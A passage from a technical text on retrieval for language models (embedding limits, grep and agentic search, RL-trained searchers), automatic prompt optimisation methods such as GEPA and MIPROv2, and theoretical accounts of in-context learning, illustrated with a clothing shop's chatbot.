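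Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20 per cent *recall* at 100, meaning that their top 100 results included less than about a fifth of the right documents. When the researchers kept only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model still found less than 60 per cent of the right documents in its top two. BM25, a keyword search method, came close to a perfect score on the full test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, made no mistakes. But when the researchers replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, against 38.9 per cent for an embedding model from the Qwen3 family.

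A shortage of dimensions can't explain these failures, because directly adjusted vectors solved the 46-document version with only 12 dimensions. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best vector they could find for each question. On nearly every dataset, these vectors retrieved at least 95 per cent of the right documents. Trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50 per cent and often retrieved less than 25 per cent.

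Fine-tuning the encoders mostly improved retrieval for the questions they were trained on. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the documents that answer them, a fine-tuned Qwen3 encoder reached 98.2 per cent recall on its training questions and 24.5 per cent on new ones. On new LIMIT questions it reached 6.8 per cent. The 95 per cent ceiling is generous because each question vector was chosen using the known answer, and there may be no rule for deriving that vector from the question's words. Still, the results suggest that the document vectors are usually placed so that some question vector would retrieve the right documents, and that the question encoder's weights are the greater limitation.

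A *multi-vector* retriever keeps one vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. It matches each token of the question with the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarities. In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a fine-tuned multi-vector retriever scored 99.8 per cent on new LIMIT questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially large to produce rankings that several vectors of modest size can produce. The drawback is a much larger index.

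### Searching more than once

Suppose a customer asks whether a coat bought at the shop's airport branch can be returned to the branch in town. According to the returns page, franchise branches have their own rules, and the list of branches shows that the airport branch is a franchise. A single search for the customer's words will probably miss the page with the franchise rules, because that page doesn't mention the airport and its relevance only becomes clear after reading the other two pages.

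One remedy is to record such links in advance. *From RAG to Memory*, by Jimenez Gutierrez, Shu and colleagues, describes HippoRAG 2, a system in which a language model builds a graph of the people, places and things in the documents. The system then ranks passages with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that relevance spreads along the links. It did 7 per cent better than the leading embedding model on tasks that depend on such links.

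The more common remedy is *agentic search*, in which the model writes a query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or answers. For the airport coat, it might search for "returns", then "airport branch", and then "franchise returns". The contents of the context then depend on the model's decisions as well as the retriever.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark of research questions that an agent has to answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages. In tests that paired several agents with several retrievers, the stronger retrievers raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches the agents needed.

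### Literal matching against embeddings

Agents that write software have long used *grep*, a command that finds every line containing a given string or pattern. It needs no encoder or index. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared it with embedding search on 116 questions about details in long chat histories, taken from the LongMemEval benchmark. They ran five models in four agent programs: their own, Chronos, and the command-line agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The search results went either straight into the context or into a file for the agent to open. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten combinations.

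| Model and agent program | Embeddings | grep | Embeddings, via file | grep, via file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |

Grep outscored embeddings in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points, when results were placed straight into the context. When results were placed in a file, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten. The agent program mattered about as much as the search method, since Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1 per cent in Chronos and 76.7 per cent in Claude Code.

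Grep's advantage may not hold in general. The smallest margin, 1.7 points, is only two questions. The agents in Chronos began every question with 15 results from an embedding search, even when grep was their only tool. Sen and colleagues also ran a second experiment that included the same full chat histories, and some scores were very different. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got 94.0 per cent with grep this time, and embeddings beat grep in Chronos by 92.2 per cent to 89.7. The questions also suit grep, because many answers are exact dates, numbers or names. Sen and colleagues say that embeddings might do better where the evidence rarely repeats the words of the question.

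In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. They removed the retriever and let agents explore the files with ordinary commands, a method they call *direct corpus interaction*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0 per cent of the questions with an embedding retriever and 80.0 per cent with direct access, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agent program also changed, so the 11-point gain may not all come from the search method.

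A smaller experiment on 100 of the questions helps explain the gain. GPT-5.4 nano scored 45 per cent with the embedding retriever, 61 per cent when it could only use grep and open files, and 73 per cent with a full set of commands. With the full set, it found an average of 28.0 per cent of the relevant documents for each question, compared with 56.7 per cent with the retriever, but it got more out of them by searching inside each one for particular names and reading the lines around them. The Sonnet results fit this explanation. Direct access succeeded on 176 questions where the retriever failed, and in 142 of these cases the retriever had returned at least one relevant document.

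Direct access gets worse quickly as a collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding other web pages, the agent made more than twice as many tool calls per question and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5 per cent. Collections with many millions of passages still need an index.

Tamang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the Gujarat report. They gave the same agent, with the same step limit, either an embedding search or tools for matching text and reading chosen lines. It answered 27.5 per cent of 51 questions with embeddings and 58.8 per cent with the text tools. But a single BM25 search with no agent scored 51.0 per cent, and the test was too small to show whether the agent's extra 7.8 points were real. A single embedding search scored 15.7 per cent, or 35.3 per cent with the best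 settings. The report is an extreme case, because it contains thousands of nearly identical figures that are hard to tell apart by their embeddings. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, and during the study they added some on points where they knew retrieval from chunks was weak.

These experiments support giving an agent both kinds of search. Text matching finds nothing if the agent can't guess a word that the document uses, although the agent can try several words. Embedding search can find a paraphrase on the first attempt, but it also returns passages that are merely on the same subject.

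### Training a model to search

Engineers can also improve a search by changing the weights of the model that runs it. The model trains on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a question, including its reasoning, its queries, the results and its final answer. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. *Search-R1* (2025) and *ReSearch* (2025) both trained models to search while they reason, and ReSearch did it with GRPO and no worked examples of good reasoning.

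The update usually applies only to the tokens the model wrote. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026), for example, leaves retrieved text out of the loss because the search tool produced it. This keeps training from also pushing the model towards reciting the pages it has read, so the update acts directly on the model's habits, such as when to search, which words to use and when to stop.

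A single reward for a whole rollout doesn't distinguish its good steps from its bad ones. When an attempt at the question about the airport coat succeeds, GRPO makes all its tokens more likely, including those of a pointless search for shoe care. When an attempt finds the franchise rules but misreads them, its good queries become less likely along with the mistake. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added rewards for intermediate retrieval steps, which improved the agents' overall results. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attempt fails, which is likely at the start of training, when agents write poor queries. *Search-GRT* (2026) uses the known answers to narrow what the search engine can return during training, so that more attempts succeed.

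*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured what such training adds, testing Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions about Wikipedia. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no extra training | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| One search, no extra training | 27.9 | 31.7 |
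| Reinforcement learning without search | 25.0 | 30.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| Retrieval Program Learning | 51.5 | 53.1 |

Training without search added 8 to 10 points, perhaps partly because the models learned to give the short answers that exact matching rewards. Training with search added about 30 points. Letting an untrained model search repeatedly was much less effective. The best such method Kim and colleagues tried scored 33.9 per cent with the smaller model and 32.0 per cent with the larger one.

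In the researchers' own method, Retrieval Program Learning, the model writes a short program for each search instead of a plain query. A program might fetch ten passages by keyword and ten by embedding, merge the lists, rerank them and print the best three. Only what the program prints enters the context, so the model can search widely without filling its window. To help the model discover good programs, the researchers made small changes to programs from unsuccessful attempts, such as adding a reranking step. They ran the altered programs and fine-tuned the model on those that found enough evidence.

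The training questions came from only two of the seven sets, but scores also rose on the other five. On PopQA, one of those five, the larger model scored 38.9 per cent with a single search and no extra training, and 53.1 per cent after training. All seven sets draw on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so these results show that the skill carries over to new questions, but not how well it would carry over to another collection.

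One model can search for text while another uses it to answer. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a search agent that finds relevant files for a separate coding model. After reinforcement learning, the agent retrieved a high-quality set of files for 43.0 per cent of test cases, against 7.0 per cent for both BM25 and an embedding model. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained a smaller search agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, to find the files that a software bug report concerns. Its first round of short queries alone beat a BM25 search on the full report by 8.19 points on one benchmark and 16.48 on another. A company that can't fine-tune its main model could still train a small model to find text for it.

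## How prompts are searched for automatically

Someone who improves a prompt by hand writes a version, tries it on some questions, and keeps it if the answers get better. This is a search for the prompt with the highest average score.

Suppose the clothing shop's engineers have 50 old customer questions with known right answers. The prompt "Answer the customer's question" scores 0.60 on them. The engineers add "Ask when the parcel arrived before you quote a deadline", and the score rises to 0.68, so they keep the sentence. Then they add "Be brief", and the score drops to 0.64, so they take it out.

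In *prompt optimisation*, software runs this loop, proposing, testing and keeping prompts while the model's weights stay fixed. Testing takes the most computation, since trying one prompt on all 50 questions takes 50 rollouts.

### APE, OPRO and MIPROv2

A program can test only a tiny fraction of the possible instructions, so it needs a way to propose promising ones. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, gives a language model a few solved examples and has it write instructions that might have produced those answers. APE then scores the instructions on other questions and returns the best. It can also run further rounds of search around the best candidates, but Chen (2026) notes in *Simplicity Goes Far* that the gains levelled off within a few rounds and that APE leaves this step off by default.

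OPRO, from 2023, gives the proposing model a history of earlier prompts and their scores, so the model can build on the ones that scored well.

Many products call a model several times for one answer, for instance to write a search query, summarise the results and then reply. DSPy is a programming framework in which engineers write such a program as a series of steps, each with its own prompt, and tune all the prompts against one final score. Its optimiser MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together. It runs the program on training questions, saves successful attempts as examples, and has a model propose instructions. In its most thorough setting, it prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each step has that many, there are 324 combinations for one step and about 105,000 for two. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which tests some combinations,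 estimates from their scores which choices tend to do well, and uses those estimates to pick the next ones to test.

### GEPA, step by step

APE, OPRO and MIPROv2 reduce each attempt to a numerical score. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes information, because an attempt also leaves a written record that a language model can read. Their optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), works as follows.

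1. GEPA divides the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set. It starts a pool of candidates that contains only the original program, and scores it on every selection question.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one step of the program whose prompt it will change.
3. It runs the candidate on a minibatch of three feedback questions. It records the reasoning, the tool calls and the results, and collects a score and written comments on each attempt.
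4. A language model reads the current prompt, the records, the scores and the comments, and rewrites the prompt for that one step.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions. If the average score doesn't rise, it discards the new version. Otherwise the new version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every selection question.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its rollouts, then returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

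The comments come from whatever produces the score. For code, they can be compiler errors, and for a question that needs several documents, they can list the documents the search missed. Suppose the shop's chatbot promises cash to a customer who paid with a gift card. A score of 0 shows only that the answer was wrong, but a comment such as "refunds on gift-card purchases go back to the card" lets the rewriting model add the right rule after one failure.

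In one experiment, the prompt for a program's second search began as a single line naming its inputs and output. GEPA's version was about a page long. It included advice against rephrasing the original question and an example: if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the next query should name the region.

Step 5 takes most of the rollouts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several Wikipedia pages, the selection set had 300 questions. Each accepted prompt used 306 rollouts in all, so a budget of 6,871 allowed at most 21 accepted prompts. On very small budgets, GEPA often returns the starting prompt unchanged. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that this happened in 15 of 21 runs with 250 calls, but in only 5 per cent of runs with 1,000 calls.

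### Choosing from the Pareto front

In step 2, GEPA could always pick the candidate with the best average, but the search then tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. Instead, it looks at which candidate does best on each question. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores on three selection questions:

| Prompt | Late return | Damaged coat | Gift card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
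| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

GEPA first keeps every prompt that has the top score, alone or tied, on at least one question, which here means all three. It then removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as high on every question and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so only A and B remain, and they form the *Pareto front*. A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

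B and C have the same average, but only B has something A lacks, a good way to handle gift cards. A later rewrite of B might keep that and improve the rest. A variant called GEPA+Merge also combines candidates directly, taking the prompt for one step from one candidate and the prompt for another step from a second candidate.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA gained 12.4 percentage points with the Pareto rule, 6.1 when it always picked the candidate with the best average, and 5.1 when it kept the four best candidates.

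### What GEPA achieved, and against what

The main experiments covered six tasks. Besides HotpotQA there were IFBench (obeying constraints on the form of an answer), HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), PUPA (using an outside model without revealing personal data) and two sets of mathematics problems. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that changes weights. These are the percentage scores for Qwen3 8B:

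| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by up to about 20, though GRPO did better on AIME-2025. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used an average of 3,936. The paper's headline claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. IFBench is otherwise the least impressive of the six results, because GEPA gained only 1.7 points there, or about five of the 294 test questions, and GRPO ended below its starting point.

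On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, the average rose by 5.6 points with MIPROv2, 12.2 with GEPA and 13.3 with GEPA+Merge.

The comparison with GRPO is too limited to show that searching for prompts beats training in general. GRPO ran for only 24,000 rollouts, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands, so it might have caught up with more. It also trained a LoRA adapter in these runs, although full fine-tuning left a similar gap on a version of HoVer. GEPA's rewriting model could read which documents a search had missed, while GRPO received only a score, so some of GEPA's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from changing text instead of weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines prompt search with weight training.

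### How much the extra machinery adds

GEPA includes a propose-and-test loop much like APE's, so some of its gains might come from that loop alone. To find out, Chen removed the comments on failures, the rewriting and the Pareto front. In this simpler version, a model saw randomly chosen solved examples and wrote a prompt, which the software kept if it beat the best so far.

On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, this simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1 per cent, but the simple search used 55 per cent fewer rollouts and cost 32 per cent less. GEPA was 6.0 points better on HotpotQA and 4.7 better on LiveBench-Math, while the simple search was 5.0 better on HoVer and 4.0 better on PUPA. However, the scores come from single runs, and Chen gave the simple search 7,068 rollouts on HoVer after a first run with 620 did badly. The results suggest that reading the record of a failure helps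 most when a task has several steps that can go wrong, and adds little when a model only needs clear rules about the form of its answer.

The model matters as much as the optimiser. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight frozen models, starting each from a one-sentence instruction to solve a chess puzzle. Four of the models showed no significant gain with any optimiser. The largest gain was 7.6 points, when an optimiser called SIMBA raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3 to 33.9 per cent. GEPA added only 0.7 points on that model, although it had the highest median gain across all eight.

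A more elaborate approach is to train the model that writes the prompts. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemini model to write prompts for a larger frozen one. On puzzles about matching brackets, the larger model scored 63.3 per cent with the starting prompt, 79.2 with GEPA's and 91.3 with the small model's, though the test had fewer than 50 questions. As with a trained retriever, this search changes the weights of the model that searches but not those of the model that answers.

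### Batches, momentum and replay in text

Prompt optimisers run into some of the same problems as training. An edit that responds to one odd failure can make other answers worse, and a later edit can undo an earlier improvement. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, tried to adapt the standard remedies from training. They worked on a *playbook*, a list of separate rules in an agent's context, and wrote the basic update as

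C_{t+1} = f(C_t, g(τ_t, r_t, C_t))

C_t is the playbook after t updates, τ_t is the record of an attempt, and r_t is its result. The function g is a model that writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, and this diagnosis takes the place of the gradient. The function f is a model that edits the playbook based on the diagnosis, and this edit takes the place of the training step.

In training, a *batch* averages the gradients from several examples so that no single one dominates. In the text version, the editing model receives diagnoses of up to three failures at once and looks for what they have in common. *Momentum* in training keeps a running average of past gradients:

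m_t = β × m_{t−1} + (1 − β) × ∇L_t

With β = 0.9, one unusual gradient changes the direction of the next step by only a tenth of its size. The text version is a running document that records each change, the reason for it and which rules seem to work. The editing model reads it before each edit, so it is less likely to reverse an earlier change when the evidence for that change is no longer in its context. The researchers also tried *replay*, which brings back tasks the agent failed earlier, and *grouped rollouts*, which let the diagnosing model compare a success and a failure on the same task.

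They tested these additions on ACE, an existing playbook method that learns from one failure at a time. The agents ran on two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ("Lite") and GPT-5.4 Nano ("Nano"), and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the diagnoses and edits. AppWorld tests agents that operate apps by writing code, and RewardBench2 tests how well a model ranks replies. BrowseComp+ is the research benchmark also called BrowseComp-Plus. The table gives percentage scores for five of the eight settings.

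| Method | AppWorld normal, Lite | AppWorld challenge, Nano | BrowseComp+, Lite | BrowseComp+, Nano | RewardBench2, Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting playbook | 78.0 | 75.8 | 28.9 | 40.7 | 67.2 |
| GEPA | 82.7 | 66.7 | 35.3 | 48.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | 83.3 | 80.7 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| ACE with batches | 88.7 | 83.4 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| ACE with running document | 88.1 | 79.4 | 36.0 | 56.4 | 69.9 |
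| ACE with grouped rollouts | 86.3 | 81.4 | 38.7 | 50.7 | 77.8 |
| All additions | 89.3 | 83.7 | 37.3 | 51.3 | 69.8 |

The remedies only partly carry over. Batches helped on AppWorld but lowered the score by 6 points on BrowseComp+ with Lite, perhaps because the failures there had little in common and the editing model had to reconcile conflicting advice. Using all the additions together was often no better than using the best one alone. The additions helped most when the starting point was poor. Starting from an empty playbook with Lite, ACE scored 44.2 per cent on AppWorld's challenge tasks without the additions and 72.4 per cent with all of them.

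Vassilyev and colleagues argue that the diagnosis makes this process learning rather than search, just as the gradient separates training from random trial and error. They concede that the analogy is loose, because a written diagnosis can be vague or wrong. Chen's results also pose a problem for the argument, because if proposals made without any diagnosis do as well on many tasks, the diagnosis isn't what produces the improvement on those tasks.

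### Overfitting to the test questions

A prompt *overfits* when it does better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones. This can happen by luck alone. Suppose an optimiser writes 20 prompts that would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and tests each on 15 questions. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 74 per cent on average, even though its true accuracy is 50 per cent.

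Chen used these numbers, 20 prompts and 15 questions, on competition mathematics. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the winning prompt scored 80 per cent on those questions and 48 per cent on the test. The test questions came from a later year's competition, which may explain some of the gap. A longer search can widen the gap, because the more candidates there are, the more likely one is to score well by luck. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on LiveBench-Math, the score on the selection questions rose and the score on new questions fell.

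The text of a prompt can also overfit, by recording answers instead of methods. The shop's optimiser might write "The customer with the green coat has until 17 November" instead of "Count 14 days from delivery". In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for command-line tasks grew from 5 lines to 195 and included five lessons named after individual benchmark tasks, some with exact file paths and the output that the checking program expected. GEPA's design partly encourages this, because Agrawal and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to save "niche and domain specific factual information". Saving such facts is useful when new questions depend on them, but harmful otherwise. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent with only 30 training examples, against 62.4 for the starting prompt, although the test had 50 questions.

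The usual safeguard is to keep some questions away from the optimiser and use them only once, at the end. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, did this for 17 optimised prompts. The average gain was 7.9 points on the questions used for selection and 5.2 on the held-out ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. In a separate experiment, the score was 95.3 per cent when the optimiser had access to the test questions and 73.4 per cent when it did not.

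Mitra and Mahmud also counted which answers changed. On 49 questions about hearsay in US law, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected 8 wrong answers but made 9 correct ones wrong. The overall score barely moved, even though about a third of the answers had changed. A shop that looked only at the average score could miss that a new prompt had improved answers about gift cards and worsened answers about exchanges.

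Even if a prompt produces a real gain on held-out questions, it may not help with the broader task. Lesort and colleagues had three models play against the chess program Stockfish using prompts that had improved their puzzle solving. The prompts did not significantly improve the quality of their moves.

### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimiser tunes a prompt for one model, and the evidence on whether the gain carries over to other models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, which was about three-quarters of the gain from running GEPA directly on GPT-4.1 Mini and more than the gain from running MIPROv2 on it.

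Other experiments found less transfer. In the chess study, moving a prompt to a different model raised the score in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in 2. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which produced the largest gain, made five of the seven other models worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried every pairing of 11 models on a test of logical inference and found an average loss of 1.4 points. Transfer can be weak even within one model family. The best prompt that Sayana and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the bracket puzzles raised that model's score by 28 points, but added only 7.5 for the larger Pro model and 5 for the smaller Flash-Lite.

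These results make sense if an optimised prompt mixes two kinds of text. Some of it describes the task, such as the advice to search for the wider region, and any model that can follow the advice should benefit. The rest corrects one model's mistakes, which another model may not make. A warning against promising cash refunds helps a chatbot that promises them too often, but could make a more cautious one refuse refunds that customers are owed.

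## What a fixed model can and cannot take from its context

A frozen model benefits from a retrieved page or an optimised prompt only as far as it can use the text. Researchers have described this use as a temporary change to the weights, as a step of gradient descent, and as Bayesian inference. These descriptions help show which tasks a prompt can prepare a model for and which need training.

### Reading as a temporary change to the weights

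A Transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes a vector for the current token by combining information from the tokens before it. A small feed-forward network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Dherin and colleagues asked whether changing W could have the same effect on the network as adding a context.

Let A be the vector when the model reads only the question, and A + δA the vector when it reads the context as well. To get the same result without the context, the network needs a change ΔW such that

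(W + ΔW)A = W(A + δA)

Subtracting WA from both sides leaves ΔW A = W δA. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (W δA)Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

Aᵀ is A written as a row, and ‖A‖² is its squared length. Multiplying the formula by A gives AᵀA = ‖A‖² in the numerator, which cancels the denominator and leaves W δA, as required. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of *rank one*, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The LoRA adapter of width 32 described earlier can have rank up to 32.

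For a small example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let the attention layer produce A = (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it, so that δA = (0, 1) and ‖A‖² = 1. With a semicolon between rows,

ΔW = [0 0; 1 0] and W + ΔW = [1 0; 1 1]

Multiplying the changed matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), the result that the original matrix gave with the context.

Real blocks also pass the attention layer's output around the feed-forward network, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, equal to δA, to the network's final bias. They tested this on a ten-layer Transformer trained on linear regression. The original network's outputs with the context matched the patched network's outputs without the context to within about 0.000001. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula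 to every token position and a more realistic block design, and also tested it on regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact version for a block modelled on Google's Gemma.

So for any context, some weight change would have had the same effect on the answer. This is the best mathematical argument for calling reading a temporary form of adaptation, but Dherin and colleagues state several limits.

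The model never computes ΔW, and its stored weights stay at W. The theorem shows only that a different calculation would have given the same output.

The change also differs for each token, because it depends on A. Suppose the context moves a second token's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 1). That token needs ΔW = [0 1; 0 0]. Adding the two changes works for both tokens, but it fails for a third token whose vector should stay at (1, 1), because the patched network would turn it into (2, 2). In general, a single fixed change can therefore only approximate the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues fitted such a change, which they call a "thought patch", to between 1 and 100 sample questions in a one-layer regression network. The patch became more accurate on new questions as the number of samples grew.

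The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. Even gibberish fed to an untrained network produces an implicit weight update, so an update doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful. Removing the context makes both δA and ΔW zero.

### When reading matches gradient descent

A stronger claim is that these implicit weight changes resemble training. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes produced by successive tokens have the form of gradient descent steps. They point out that this is partly just algebra, since anyone can write any series of weight changes as gradient steps by choosing a loss to fit. The comparison means more when an engineer would have chosen that loss for the task.

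There is a simple case where it is. Suppose the context has two worked examples, in which an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and the question is what 3 gives. A model with a single weight ω predicts ωx. Starting from ω = 0, the gradient of the squared-error loss ½Σ(ωx − y)² is

−(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10

With a learning rate of 0.2, one gradient step raises ω to 2, and the model predicts 6.

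A *linear attention* layer, a simplified kind that skips the usual normalisation, can reach the same answer without changing a weight. It multiplies the question's input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by the examples' answers, which gives 6 and 24, adds them up and scales the total by 0.2. The result is again 6, because the layer has done the same multiplications in a different order. (The learning rate here was chosen so that one step is enough. Usually one step goes only part of the way.)

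Following earlier work by von Oswald and others, Dherin and colleagues prove this equivalence for linear attention, but only when the layer's weights have particular values. For ordinary attention, they have experimental evidence. They compared the implicit changes in a Transformer pretrained on regression with the changes from fine-tuning it on the same examples. Both sets of changes lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

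Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether the match extends to retrieved documents. They proved that one linear attention layer can perform one gradient step for a simplified RAG system, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features from the question and the documents. In tests on artificial linear data, a trained layer behaved almost exactly like the gradient step. The match weakened when they added nonlinear layers and used real data with extreme values, such as California house prices. It weakened less on bicycle-rental data, whose features stayed within a narrow range. Li and colleagues don't claim that language models literally perform gradient descent as they process text.

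Xu and colleagues, who call an agent's stored notes a memo rather than a memory, accept that attention can act like gradient descent in simplified networks, but they reply that the resulting skill is lost when the examples are removed. The equivalence still counts against the idea that a context can only select answers a model already has. A linear attention layer that reads "1 gives 2" and "2 gives 4" can calculate the effect of "multiply by 2" from the examples without having stored that rule.

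### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues explain where such abilities come from and where they stop. Pretraining shows a network sequences from a great many tasks without labelling them, so the network can predict well only by working out which task it is facing. The best possible predictor in this situation is Bayesian:

p(next | context) = Σ_τ p(next | τ, context) × p(τ | context)

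p(τ | context) ∝ p(context | τ) × p(τ)

Here τ is a task and p(τ) is how often it came up in pretraining. The first line averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the context. In the second line, a context makes a task more probable if the task would have been likely to produce that context. If a context begins with three sentences of French, for example, nearly all the weight goes to tasks that continue in French. A network with enough capacity and training should come close to this predictor.

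On this account, a prompt is extra evidence. It can concentrate probability on one task that pretraining covered, but if a task's prior probability p(τ) is zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

The coin experiments described earlier show both cases. The networks had trained on coins of uniformly random bias, for which the best prediction after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Six ordinary flips couldn't prepare them for a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads, but in theory a longer prefix would work. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the formula gives 201/1,002, or 0.201, and ten more heads in a row would raise this only to 0.209. A long enough prefix can therefore bring an ideal predictor's estimates arbitrarily close to 0.2.

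The soft prompt did the same with only six vectors. Genewein and colleagues tuned it on sequences of 50 flips, and its predictions were only slightly worse at 200. They also tried six-item prefixes with less freedom, in which each item was either a blend of heads and tails or any pair of numbers, but these didn't reach the best possible score.

### The mixture that no prefix could produce

For the second target, each sequence came from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The table compares the best predictions for this mixture with those for a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly at random.

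| Flips so far | Chance of heads, 0.2 and 0.8 mixture | Chance of heads, uniformly random bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 6 heads and 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The 0.8 coin is about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely as the 0.2 coin to produce ten heads in a row. After ten heads, the predictor for the mixture therefore assigns almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin, and the probability it gives to heads never exceeds 0.80. The predictor for a random bias gives heads a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, because it allows for higher biases, such as 0.95. Six heads and four tails make the 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as the 0.2 coin in the mixture, but in the random-bias case they suggest that the coin is close to fair.

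A prefix can't turn one predictor into the other. Putting three heads and three tails first would lower the prediction after ten heads from 0.92 to 14/18, or 0.78, which is close to the target. But the prediction after a single head would then be 5/9, or 0.56, when it should be 0.68. The prefix makes the predictor slower to change its estimate, but matching the mixture requires moving quickly to 0.2 or 0.8 and staying there.

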